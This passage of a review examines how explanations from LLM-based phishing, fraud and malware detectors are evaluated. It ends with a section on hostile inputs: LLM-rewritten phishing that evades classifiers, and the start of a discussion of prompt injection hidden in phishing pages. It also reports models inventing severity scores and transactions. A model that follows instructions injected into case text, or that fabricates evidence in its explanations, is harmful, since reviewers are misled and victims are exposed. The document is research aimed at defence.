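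The researchers graded the explanations with three automatic scores. Topic coherence measures how closely the words are related in meaning. The other two have simple formulas:

Perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The probabilities in the first formula come from a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 25, the perplexity would be 25. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, while higher scores are better on the other two measures.

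| Source of the explanation | Perplexity | Topic coherence | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 25 | 0.35 | 41 |
| Full system without the simplifier | 33 | 0.32 | 27 |
| One model reasoning step by step | 47 | 0.28 | 21 |

Scores such as reading ease and perplexity don't take the email or the label into account. "The flag came from the footer" and "The flag came from the domain" both have six words and seven syllables, so their reading ease is identical. If the flag actually came from the footer, the second sentence is false but might still get a better perplexity score, since articles about phishing mention domains far more often than footers.

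Removing the simplifier made all three scores worse, although it plays no part in choosing the label. The scores therefore changed with the wording while the reasons for the label stayed the same. The simplifier can also introduce an error that none of the scores would reveal. Its published prompt includes an instruction to combine the three agents' reasons but doesn't mention their weights. If the system gave the headers a weight of 0.8 and the text only 0.1, the explanation could still be mostly about the text.

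### Expert opinion

Xue and colleagues also had a cybersecurity expert write analyses of some of the phishing emails. The share of the expert's words that appeared in the system's explanations was 0.59 for the full system and 0.42 without the simplifier. A second measure, which compares meaning instead of exact words, gave 0.82 and 0.64.

These comparisons do depend on the email. The macro explanation, for example, would probably share few words with an expert's analysis of the payroll email. But an expert would write about the lookalike domain, so replacing the footer explanation with the domain explanation would raise the score. Counting shared words also doesn't penalize additions, so an explanation that listed every common sign of phishing could score well. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets contain no true explanations to compare with, which is why they used indirect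 measures.

In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis*, Cohen (2025) had an expert rate the explanations directly. Cohen's tool loads a suspicious page in isolation, records what the page's code does, and gives a summary of the evidence to a small language model running in the user's browser. The model returns a verdict and its reasons. The best of the small models labelled 92 percent of 200 pages correctly.

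A security expert rated 90 percent of a sample of explanations "correct and sufficient", 8 percent partly correct or vague, and about 2 percent wrong. Cohen does not give the size of the sample. If it was 50, the 2 percent would be a single explanation, and the true error rate could range from almost zero to about 11 percent.

The expert judged correctness by whether the explanation identified the threat, such as by calling a phishing page phishing, so this criterion overlaps heavily with label accuracy. The expert also judged whether the explanation mentioned the key evidence and whether someone with moderate technical knowledge could follow it. The domain explanation would do well on all three criteria.

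Expert reviewers can catch false statements about a web page. In one case, the model described a page as asking for credit card details when it asked only for email credentials. Cohen suspects that words such as "secure account" prompted the mistake. But reviewers can also credit an explanation with evidence it doesn't contain. For a fake Facebook page, Cohen lists six reasons from the model, including a suspicious web address, missing security protections, and a domain that did not match the page's title. Cohen then praises the explanation for identifying data exfiltration and a hidden frame, neither of which is among the six.

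Cohen's tool already records the page's behaviour, so software could check many of the model's statements against that record. This would test grounding more reliably than an expert's overall impression, but it would not show which of the recorded facts led to the verdict.

### Agreement with a known attack

A written record of an attack is a firmer standard than an expert's opinion. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on logs of computer activity, such as which programs ran and which connections they made. The researchers staged 25 of the benchmark's 51 scenarios, including 20 attacks, so they knew every step. They took the other 26 from a public collection with documented attacks.

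Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised the record of each attack in a paragraph, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well that paragraph supported a model's explanation, from 1 to 5. Flash was instructed to reward relevant attack behaviour and file names, and to penalise contradictions and irrelevant details. The average scores were 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was a real attack, 4.23 for finding stolen data, 4.42 for finding ways an attacker had kept access, and 4.64 for finding lateral movement (spreading to other machines).

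Both Gemini models were also among the five tested, but the judge's scores did not obviously favour them. On alerts, it gave them the two lowest scores. Two researchers rated 30 explanations by hand, and the judge's scores were within one point of their consensus 93.3 percent of the time.

The judge saw only explanations of attacks that the models had correctly detected, which is the main limitation of these grades. GPT-5 averaged a perfect 5.00 on lateral movement, but on the preprocessed logs it found only 2 of the 24 instances. Its average therefore covers very few explanations, perhaps for the easiest cases.

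The selection also excludes every false alarm. On the alert task, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all ten attacks in the preprocessed logs but flagged 134 of 166 harmless segments. An analyst using it would mostly read explanations of false alarms, none of which count towards its score of 3.36. In the earlier phishing example, this would mean grading the explanation of the payroll email but not that of the supplier's genuine invoice.

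The selection is practical because a false alarm has no attack for the explanation to match. Anand and colleagues instead read the explanations of 19 false alarms that at least four of the models had raised. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, two models treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as a sign that someone was destroying evidence. The name was in the log, so this explanation was grounded but misleading.

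The researchers conclude that the models are highly sensitive to unusual names. To confirm this, they would need to give the task an ordinary name and run the models again. The same test would be useful for correct detections, because a model might flag an attack because of a suspicious file name and then describe the attack accurately from the rest of the log. Its explanation would get a high score, but an attacker who chose a more ordinary name might escape detection.

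The benchmark therefore measures whether an explanation gives accurate evidence about the case, which is valuable to an analyst, but not whether that evidence produced the label. The judge would probably score the domain explanation highly and penalise the footer explanation for citing an irrelevant detail.

### Diagnosing errors from the models' own explanations

An explanation can describe a case well and still be a poor guide to why a classifier fails. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* uses models' explanations to study why they fail. Its researchers collected up to 100 errors of each kind from each model on phishing websites, and all errors on harmless ones, then had Gemini summarise the reasons in the explanations and sort them into seven categories.

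For 100 phishing sites that GPT-4.1 had called harmless, all the explanations cited a lack of phishing signals, and 63 cited signs that the site was trustworthy. The study concludes that most of the models miss phishing mainly because they do not detect clear signals. But a model that has labelled a site harmless will nearly always write that it found nothing suspicious, whatever led to the label, so citing a lack of signals largely repeats the label.

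GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged seven harmless sites, and all seven explanations cited a request for personal data, a mismatch in branding or content, and a suspicious address. The study attributes such errors largely to the models' sensitivity to data requests. This is plausible, but the study did not count how often explanations of correct labels mentioned the same things, or test whether removing the login forms changed the labels. If the explanations were unfaithful, a developer who relied on this diagnosis could try to fix the wrong problem.

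Another part of the study has better evidence about what affects the models. The researchers asked the models to name the brand that each phishing site was imitating, and varied the inputs. Llama named the right brand for 89.26 percent of sites from a screenshot alone, but for only 63.46 percent when it also had the web address. Adding the address therefore changed the results, whether or not Llama's explanations mentioned it. About half of the failures with both inputs were refusals to answer, which contain no reasons to summarise.

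### Correctness relative to the classifier

*EXPLICATE* (2025), a paper on a phishing detector, reports a grade that sounds much closer to faithfulness. The detector's classifier labels emails with 98.4 percent accuracy. LIME and SHAP score the classifier's features, and another component gives the features readable names, such as "urgency_keywords" instead of "feature_26". A language model, DeepSeek v3, then turns the scores into an explanation in one of four styles.

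The evaluation used 25 phishing emails and 25 legitimate ones. The explanations averaged 94.2 percent for correctness relative to the classifier's outputs and 96.8 percent for agreement with its label. The 94.2 percent would be good evidence that the explanations matched the LIME and SHAP scores if a grader had compared every stated reason with them.

The paper does not state who or what graded the explanations, or how they were judged correct. It mentions cybersecurity experts in connection with the LIME and SHAP explanations, but describes the assessment of DeepSeek's text only as a "technical evaluation". The 94.2 percent figure cannot be a simple share of the 50 emails, because 47 correct explanations would give 94 percent and 48 would give 96 percent. It also doesn't match any whole number out of 200, the total for four styles. It may be an average of finer scores. The paper's conclusion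 describes the same figure as accuracy in "feature mapping", which seems to refer to a different step.

The figure for agreement with the label is easier to interpret but less useful. An explanation agrees with the label if it describes a flagged email as phishing, even if all its reasons are false.

One sample explanation shows why the missing details matter. In the "technical" style, DeepSeek listed three signs of phishing with a severity score for each: urgency keywords (CVSS 7.4), a credential-harvesting URL (CVSS 8.2) and action manipulation (CVSS 6.8). CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates software flaws from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage would result. An urgent phrase in an email is not a software flaw, so it has no CVSS score.

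DeepSeek most likely made these numbers up, since nothing in the system as described could have produced them. The classifier outputs a probability, LIME and SHAP output contributions to it, and the renaming component changes only the names. DeepSeek also receives some general guidelines, which might have included a request for severity ratings, but they could not have supplied a valid CVSS score for a phrase. A grader who checked the text against the classifier's outputs should have marked all three numbers as errors, yet the paper presents the sample as an example of technical detail. A score of 8.2 would look like a measurement to a busy analyst.

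An explanation could accurately report the words that LIME scores highest and still leave out most of what produced the label. The classifier gave a short email about a suspended account a 99.94 percent probability of being phishing. The three highest published LIME scores for that email were 0.013 for "account", 0.011 for "Click" and 0.008 for "verify". By LIME's estimate, removing all three words would lower the probability by only about three percentage points, and the classifier would still label the email as phishing.

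DeepSeek also receives the email, so it could write a convincing explanation without using the LIME and SHAP scores. *EXPLICATE* could test this by shuffling the scores before passing them to DeepSeek. If the explanations stayed the same, they would not be describing the classifier.

### Tracing each statement to a computed score

Researchers outside phishing detection have developed stricter checks for narrated attributions. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the order of importance an explanation gives to the features and the direction in which each one supposedly pushed the prediction. Software then compares both with the SHAP values. In one trial, the method flagged 8 of 60 explanations. Seven of these contained real mistakes or were too vague to check, and the other was flagged wrongly.

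Such checks find many errors that a quick reading would miss. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines an explanation of why a borrower was high-risk. The text was fluent and named the correct risk level, so it would have passed a check for agreement with the label. But three of its four checkable statements were backwards. It said the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a business venture raised the risk, although the scores in the prompt showed that they lowered it.

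In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), small language models gave the correct direction of effect for only 71 to 76 percent of features. Across all the models tested, 86 percent of the errors involved presenting a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some of these features merely sounded bad. In a German credit dataset, for example, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour, but the models often described it as a drawback. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support a rejection, the models sometimes invented a reason.

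The same could happen with the payroll email. A language model given a high score for the footer might write about something more familiar instead.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, built a more thorough audit for a system that advises on students' course choices. The system estimates how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. It breaks each estimate down into an average effect, contributions from the student's characteristics, and a remainder that those contributions do not explain. For one student, the calculation in percentage points was:

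| Part of the estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Average effect for all students | 22.89 |
| Attends a private school | −4.63 |
| Above-average mathematics achievement | −4.09 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +3.82 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +3.06 |
| Joint effect of mathematics achievement and school climate | −1.56 |
| Remainder | +2.01 |
| **Estimate for this student** | **21.50** |

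A language model puts the calculation into words, and the audit checks the result in four layers:

1. The numbers must add up to the estimate. Each cited characteristic must appear with its actual value and its own contribution, and every number in the text must come from the calculation.
2. The cited characteristics must be ones that truly influence the estimate.
3. The recommendation must match the one that the estimate supports.
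4. The system must not recommend the courses to students whom they would harm.

The CVSS scores and the reversed statements about the borrower would fail the first layer. The domain explanation would fail too, because the domain contributed zero points to the payroll email's score. The audit needs to link each number to a particular characteristic. Otherwise, "the domain added 65 points" would pass, because 65 appears in the calculation as the footer's contribution.

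Statements without numbers are harder to audit, so Pan and colleagues restrict the language model's general comments to a short list of phrases derived from the original estimates, for example that lower mathematics achievement goes with larger benefits. A phishing tool could do the same, although its explanations would become more repetitive.

They then trained a small language model on about 7,000 audited explanations to produce both estimates and explanations by itself. On real student data, 98.8 percent of its explanations passed the audit, and none contained invented figures. But the model writes its own breakdown of the estimate, and in the simulations the check on numbers compared the text with that breakdown. Passing shows that the output is consistent, but doesn't show that the model reached its estimate by adding up the contributions in the breakdown. The second layer, which compares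 the cited characteristics with an outside standard, is therefore necessary.

The audit also can't correct a bad estimate. In simulations where the researchers knew the true effects, the small model learned accurate estimates almost perfectly, but it also repeated a less accurate system's errors in equally fluent text. Pan and colleagues conclude that fluency is not evidence of correctness, which is a good reason not to rely on perplexity or reading ease.

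### Which grades would detect the wrong explanation

The table applies the grades to two of the explanations of the payroll email. The macro explanation cites an attachment that does not exist, while the domain explanation cites real evidence that the classifier did not use.

| Grade | Would it detect the macro explanation? | Would it detect the domain explanation? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
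| Perplexity, coherence and reading ease (Xue and colleagues) | No | No | Style only |
| Overlap with an expert's analysis (Xue and colleagues) | Probably | No | Agreement with an expert |
| Expert ratings (Cohen) | Yes, if the expert checks the email | No | Mostly agreement with the known threat, with some grounding |
| Match with the recorded attack (Anand and colleagues) | Probably | No | Agreement with the known truth |
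| Correctness relative to the classifier (*EXPLICATE*) | Unclear | Only if the grader checked the scores | Unclear |
| Layered audit (Pan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the computed contributions are right | Grounding in the computed contributions |

Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from an outside model as a control, and the same control would work for these grades. If explanations from a language model that sees only the email and its label get grades as high as the product's, a high grade is not evidence that the product's explanations describe the classifier.

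## Fraud investigation systems and the published record on their explanations

Some fraud teams are trying agents that write a full case report instead of attaching a few sentences to a flagged case. Published evaluations mostly measure whether the agent's verdict is right. They rarely check whether the evidence in the report is true, or whether the agent based its verdict on that evidence.

### An agent that overruled the classifier

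Sharma tested such an agent on the simulated PaySim payments, after removing the sender balance fields that had revealed which payments were fraudulent. The agent used the language model Llama 3.3 70B and investigated 60 difficult cases, defined as payments with a classifier score between 0.2 and 0.8. Sharma picked 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate payments because a random sample of such cases would have contained almost no frauds.

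The agent began each case with only a case number and gathered evidence with the four tools described earlier. One tool measured how closely the payment resembled known cases by returning its distances to the two nearest frauds and the two nearest legitimate payments. Sharma instructed the agent to use at least two kinds of evidence and to treat the classifier's score as the strongest single signal. The agent then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", which would pass the case to a person, and write down its reasons.

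The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases, or 65.0 percent. A rule that labeled a payment as fraud if its score was at least 0.5 would have been right in 43, or 71.7 percent. The two methods differed in eight cases, and the agent was wrong in six of them.

The six-to-two split could easily be chance. If the agent and the classifier were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256, or about 0.29. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent is worse than the classifier, but it also gives no evidence that the agent is better, which a bank would need to justify the extra step.

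In all eight disagreements, the classifier's score was above 0.5, the agent answered "not fraud", and its rationale cited the smaller distance to a legitimate case. The six errors were therefore missed frauds, and the two corrections were false alarms that the agent cleared. The accuracy comparison thus depends heavily on the share of cases that are fraudulent. In a similar set of difficult payments, only 184 of 103,165 were fraudulent. If the agent overruled the classifier at the same rates there, it would clear about 6,900 false alarms and miss about 37 frauds that the classifier had caught. Its accuracy would be more than six percentage points above the classifier's. These rates are very rough because they come from only eight cases, but they show why Sharma warns against reading the two accuracy figures as estimates for a working system.

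### The strongest evidence and the evidence that decided

A reviewer can learn from the report on one of the six errors that someone had withdrawn 411,566.70 units of currency, a larger amount than in about 94 percent of withdrawals. The destination account had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave the withdrawal a score of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values also pointed towards fraud.

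In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then wrongly concluded that the withdrawal was not fraud, because the nearest legitimate case was closer (at a distance of 0.014) than the nearest fraud (0.072).

The remark that the score was the strongest evidence probably repeats the prompt, which had ranked the score first. It seems to misdescribe the decision, since the verdict went against the score. The distances are a more believable reason, because they favoured the verdict and the same pattern appeared in all eight disagreements. A single rationale can therefore be wrong about the weight of one piece of evidence and still name the piece the agent seems to have followed.

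That makes the report more useful to a reviewer than a bare verdict, which would offer no reasoning to question. The reviewer could ask why a resemblance to one legitimate payment should outweigh everything else. The reviewer could also question the distances. A large collection of past cases is more likely to contain a close match than a small one, so if the tool had more legitimate cases to search than frauds, its distances would tend to favour "not fraud". The reviewer would have to examine the argument even if it seemed coherent, since all six errors came with a coherent rationale.

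Sharma inferred the role of the distances from the transcripts and did not test it by changing the evidence. A tester could swap the two distances, leave everything else unchanged and run the agent several times. If the verdict usually changed to "fraud", it had been based on the distances, and if it stayed the same, the reason given in the rationale was wrong. The log of tool calls does not show which is true, because the agent retrieved the same four kinds of evidence in the same order in all 60 cases.

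The agent never chose "escalate", so Sharma devised a rule for passing cases to a person. It applies when the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong on both, but Sharma designed the rule after seeing the results for the same 60 cases.

A larger problem with any rule that relies on disagreement is that it misses cases in which the agent and the classifier are both wrong. The published totals imply 15 such cases, nearly twice the number in which the two disagreed. Sharma points out that every tool drew on the same classifier and features, so the agent had no independent evidence with which to correct the classifier. A reviewer might mistake the agent's agreement for independent confirmation.

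### Evidence graded without the case records

*FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud analyst assistant (FAA) that can find evidence not reflected in a classifier's score. Given the transaction number of a suspicious card payment, the assistant plans a step, writes code to search the transaction database, and interprets the result. It might compare the amount with the cardholder's past spending, or the shop's location with the cardholder's home. It repeats this until it judges that it has enough evidence, which takes about five to seven steps on average. Another component then writes a report, and a "detective agent" reads the report and decides whether the payment was fraudulent. All the components use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

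Shuster and colleagues ran 500 investigations, half of them into fraudulent payments, on two synthetic datasets. The verdicts had F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99. In a separate check, GPT-4o labelled 29 of 50 payments correctly when given just the details of each payment, so the search through past transactions probably helped a lot.

The F1 scores show that the reports contain enough information for a language model to reach the right verdict. The detective agent relies on the report, so the text influences the verdict, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the scores don't show which statements in the report influenced the verdict, or whether they were true, since an invented fact that pointed to the right verdict would also have helped the score.

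The researchers had a language model rate each item of evidence on a five-point scale for how much it affected the suspicion of fraud, how relevant it was, how much new knowledge it added and how logically it fitted with the rest of the report. The model rated about 71 to 72 percent of the items as having a high impact and 65 to 76 percent as adding new knowledge. It rated every item as relevant and consistent with the others.

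These ratings are little evidence of whether a report is true, because the published prompt gives the grading model the report but not the transaction records. Suppose a report stated that someone had used the card in two distant cities within an hour, when the records showed only one city. The statement would be relevant, new, highly suspicious and consistent with a verdict of fraud, so it could get top marks on all four questions. The prompt also includes a warning that the grader could lose its job for overrating a bad report, which may make it stricter, but it still wouldn't have the records.

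The ratings also apply to a different text from the one the reviewer sees. The grader rated the system's full report, from which the system then selects the most important evidence for the final version. If the selection left out the evidence in a cardholder's favour, the ratings would not change.

Most merchant names in one dataset contained the word "fraud", and GPT-4o labelled every payment as fraudulent until the researchers removed it. The word was a cue much like the footer in the payroll email. Removing it was sensible preparation, but the researchers could also have tested the explanations by putting the word back into some of the names, finding the verdicts that changed, and counting how many of the reports for those verdicts mentioned the merchant's name.

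### Ratings presented as time savings

In the United States, banks that suspect money laundering must file a suspicious activity report, which includes a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes. The paper describes a system that uses several AI agents to draft these narratives for an investigator to edit.

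Naik and colleagues first tried giving the case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In complicated cases, the models invented transactions and interactions even when prompted not to, and correcting the drafts took up all the time the models had saved. The new system therefore includes an agent that compares the amounts, dates and identities in a draft with the original data. This check is useful, but they don't report how many errors it caught or missed.

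Six experienced investigators rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06, which the paper converts to 70 and 61 percent by dividing by five. Its conclusion describes the second figure as a time saving of about 61 percent, although nobody timed the work. On this conversion, drafts with the lowest possible rating from every investigator would still count as saving 20 percent of the time. The study had no comparison group of investigators working without the drafts, and the paper does not give the number of drafts.

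The investigators rated how well each draft captured the key elements of a report, which are mainly evidence about the case. This focus is right because police may act on the report and have little use for details of how the bank's classifier works. But the ratings don't measure how often individual statements are wrong, and a single invented transfer could mislead a criminal investigation.

Results from live use can be just as hard to attribute to the explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports on a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money. Under the bank's older rules, analysts confirmed 61 percent of 211 alerts a month, or about 129 mules. With the new system, they confirmed 89 percent of 302 alerts a month, or about 269 mules. The bank introduced the new classifier and the written explanations at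 the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The analysts who confirmed the alerts could read the explanations. If a persuasive explanation made an analyst more willing to confirm a doubtful alert, the success rate would rise without any more mules being found. As evidence on the explanations themselves, the paper reports feedback from analysts that the text made alerts easier to sort. Having a second group of analysts decide the same alerts without the text would show whether the text affected decisions.

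### Changing the facts of a case

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) test explanations by changing the evidence. Their system recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating a money-laundering alert, and it must cite a specific record or policy for each main claim. They then change one fact, for example by removing the customer's link to a high-risk business partner. The recommendation should change as expected, and the new explanation should no longer cite the removed link.

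On simulated data, the system scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations, 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims, and 0.76 for its response to changed facts. These scores measure different things, so the gaps between them can't be interpreted precisely. The results do fit other studies, which found it easier to cite real evidence than to show that the evidence mattered.

The 0.76 may also reflect good judgment as well as faithfulness, because the expected change comes from knowledge of how money laundering works. If a tester corrected the lookalike domain in the payroll email, a sensible filter would become less suspicious, but the filter that relied on the footer would keep its label. That filter would fail this test even if its explanation had correctly named the footer. To measure faithfulness alone, Torres and colleagues would need to compare each explanation with the change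 that occurred, whether or not it was expected.

### A verdict computed from the stated claims

Another approach is to build the link between reasons and verdict into the system. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, does this for malware, or harmful software. A language model reads data extracted from a program and lists claims about it, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The model does not choose the verdict. A fixed rule computes a score:

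Score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

The multipliers for severities 1 to 5 are 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The table applies Choi's weights to an invented program.

| Claim | Severity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses system functions common in malware | 4 | 2.2 × 1.25 | 2.75 |
| It arranges to start with the computer | 3 | 2.0 × 1.00 | 2.00 |
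| It contains an unfamiliar web address | 2 | 1.0 × 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A known publisher signed it | 3 | −1.5 × 1.00 | −1.50 |
| **Total** | | | **4.00** |

The thresholds vary between language models. For GLM-5.2, a score below 3.025 means benign, 6.05 or more means malicious, and anything in between means suspicious. This program is therefore rated suspicious. Without the claim about starting with the computer, its score would be 2.00 and its verdict benign. A reviewer can work out the effect of any claim by subtraction, without running the language model again.

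This guarantees that the listed claims produced the score, which none of the self-explanations in the earlier experiments could guarantee, but the claims could still be false. If the model misread a harmless piece of text as an instruction to start with the computer, the rule would still add 2.00 points, and the list would accurately explain a wrong verdict. An optional second step has a language model judge whether the data supports each claim, but the rule that Choi evaluated ignores those judgments.

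The rule also doesn't show why the model made a claim or chose its severity. In Choi's collection, the type of processor a program was built for was enough to separate harmful from harmless Windows programs with 86.9 percent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each group. A language model could raise the severity of its claims about a program's behaviour because of the processor type, which would then influence the verdict without appearing among the claims.

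The guarantee also came with lower accuracy than asking the same language model directly for a verdict. On 1,195 programs, the direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models Choi tested, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Choi had set the category weights by hand, so a better rule might narrow the gap, but choosing the best possible threshold after seeing the correct answers did not close it.

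Using a fixed rule to derive verdicts from a model's claims does not make the verdicts stable, because the model may list different claims each time. In ten runs on 30 Windows programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict every time for 15 programs with the rule and for 19 when asked for a verdict directly. The rule does allow an exact audit. Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts from their claims and got the original result every time, including for two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Choi did not measure whether the claims were correct, whether experts agreed with them or whether they helped analysts.

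### A survey of the evidence

Gabani's survey covers 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work, 18 of which concern fraud, scams, phishing or investigations. Most of the 18 report how well a system performed on stored data. None gives a clear figure for the time or money needed per decision, and none tests calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 80 percent of the cases given an 80 percent probability of fraud turn out to be fraud.

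Gabani counts only three of the 18 as having evidence from people. One compares a system for detecting telephone fraud with human reviewers, and another is an experiment on phishing warnings with 750 participants. The third, the set of 500 investigations by Shuster and colleagues, shouldn't count because a language model graded it. Gabani also leaves out the six investigators who rated the drafts of Naik and colleagues. Correcting both errors would still leave three, only one of which concerns an investigation agent's reports.

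Gabani proposes five minimum requirements for evidence before a system goes into use. Four cover speed, cost, the threshold for acting on a verdict, and resistance to attacks such as instructions hidden in case records. The fifth, an "explanation-integrity floor", requires that retrieved evidence support the explanations and that tests can detect invented or unfaithful ones. Gabani considers this one of the weakest areas of the published evidence.

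The floor sensibly includes both grounding and faithfulness, but it can be read generously because it doesn't specify a test or a passing score. When Gabani applies the requirements to the assistant built by Shuster and colleagues, he credits it with substantial evidence about individual cases and lists speed, cost, calibration, thresholds and attacks as missing, but doesn't mention that the grader never saw the transaction records. The table applies the floor more strictly to the systems in this section.

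| System | Who or what judged the explanations? | Did the evaluation report how often statements matched the records? | Did anyone establish that the stated reasons affected the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent (Sharma) | Sharma, by reading transcripts | No | No |
| Card-fraud assistant (Shuster and colleagues) | A language model | No | Only for the report as a whole, by design |
| Money-laundering narratives (Naik and colleagues) | Six investigators | No | No |
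| Money-laundering triage (Torres and colleagues) | Automated checks | Yes, for citations | Partly, by changing facts |
| Malware claims (Choi) | Nobody | No | Yes, by design |

Gabani suggests that future work compare how well reviewers detect invented or unsupported reasons in different kinds of explanation. Such experiments with fraud analysts would be valuable, but they could miss the domain explanation of the payroll email because it contains nothing invented.

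The survey's counts are best read as a description of the papers Gabani found. Gabani alone chose and classified the sources, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have made the same decisions. Gabani describes the work as a structured narrative survey, not an exhaustive review. It included an extra search for studies of fairness and working systems in content moderation, but no similar search for studies of speed and cost in fraud detection, so part of the difference between the two fields may come from the search. Banks have good reason not to publish details that would help criminals, so unpublished tests of explanations may exist.

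Gabani stopped adding sources to the counts in May 2026. The sources don't include the study by Torres and colleagues, which appeared in April and directly addresses the weakness Gabani identifies. Newer work also includes *AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on real cases of money laundering through blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. It gives each language model the same tools and instructions, so differences in the results are easier to attribute to the model. Many of these ledgers are public, so a tester could check whether every transfer an agent cites took place.

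## Tests with hostile inputs and poisoned classifiers

In phishing and fraud, the suspect writes much of the text that the explanation will cite and, unlike someone writing a film review, has a reason to mislead the classifier. The sender of the payroll email chose its wording, deadline and footer, and can change any of them after learning which emails get through.

This makes grounding a weaker check. An accurate quotation shows only that the sender wrote the sentence. Other evidence is harder for the sender to control, such as the domain's registration date or whether the employee has received mail from that address before. In a payment case, the fraudster picks the amount and writes the payment reference, but the bank's records show how old the account is. An explanation would be more useful if it marked which facts came from the suspect.

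Gabani found that researchers rarely test fraud systems against attack, so most of the evidence on attacks comes from phishing, AI agents and general text classification.

### Four outcomes of a hostile input

A hostile input can affect the label, the explanation or both. The table shows what might happen after the sender alters the payroll email.

| Outcome | Label and explanation | Likely result |
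|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, poor explanation | Legitimate, "because the email contains a number" | A reviewer who reads it will probably look again |
| Wrong label, convincing explanation | Legitimate, "because it gives the correct payday and reads like a normal payroll notice" | The reviewer releases the email |
| Right label, misdirected evidence | Phishing, "because of an unusual link", which the sender added and which leads to the payroll provider's real help page | The reviewer checks the link, finds it genuine and may release the email |
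| No effect | The same as before the change | The same as before the change |

A test that scores only labels counts the first two outcomes as failures and the last two as successes. It therefore misses the problem in the third, where the filter was right but its explanation pointed the reviewer to a decoy. The first outcome is less harmful than the second only if someone reads the explanation. When a system closes "harmless" cases automatically, as Microsoft's triage agent does, even a nonsensical explanation may go unread.

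### Rewritten and obfuscated messages

The simplest attack is to make the same request in different words. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran ten phishing detectors on phishing messages written by people and on messages written or rewritten by language models. They scored the labels by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the language models' text, and the other rose from 0.22 to 0.27. SecureNet, the best detector on human writing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of messages came from different collections, which may account for part of the drop.

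The results also depended on how the attacker produced the text. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 on messages rewritten by one method and 0.01 on messages rewritten by another. When Chen and colleagues changed only the language model that wrote the messages, the commercial detector PhishingV3 scored between 0.05 and 0.50. A vendor's single figure for robustness therefore means little without a description of the attack.

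In the benchmark, phishing messages that SecureNet caught but PhishingV3 missed were less likely to contain urgent wording than those both detectors caught, by 23 to 41 percentage points depending on which language model had written them. Requests to log in or submit information were also less common in the missed messages. The benchmark measured only labels, but explanations of phishing labels often cite these signs. If a criminal removes them, a filter can wrongly label the email legitimate and give a convincing explanation that accurately cites the absence of urgent language.

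Voice-phishing classifiers have the same weakness. *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) used commercial language models to rewrite real scam scripts and reports that the new transcripts kept their meaning but got past the classifiers. This result also concerns only the classifiers' labels, not explanations of them.

One defence is to train on rewritten messages. In Xue and colleagues' phishing detection system, an extra agent writes subtle variants of phishing and legitimate emails for training. The training rewards accurate final labels, so the system could learn to label rewritten emails correctly without learning to explain those labels any better.

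*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model looks for suspicious alterations in a text, reverses them and explains what it changed. Another model then classifies the cleaned text. Across three collections of short texts, the system lowered the average success rate of one kind of attack from 37.3 to 24.2 percent. Two people rated the explanations for 40 successful defences. Clarity averaged 4.09 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for a version without step-by-step reasoning.

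These ratings measure plausibility, and they leave out every case where the defence failed, which is where a clear explanation could do the most harm. One published explanation was clear but partly wrong. It correctly identified that an attack had changed "goal" to "gaol" in a question about New Year's resolutions, but it called the two words homophones, although "gaol" sounds like "jail". It also said the likely purpose was to get past keyword filters, when the attack was meant to make a classifier misjudge whether two questions had the same meaning.

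### Instructions hidden in the case text

A language model may follow text in a case as an instruction instead of assessing it as evidence, and an attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested prompt injection on phishing websites. An attacker can't alter a phishing site freely, because it still has to work and look normal to victims. But a language model can read parts of a page that visitors are unlikely to notice, so the attacker can put instructions for the model there.

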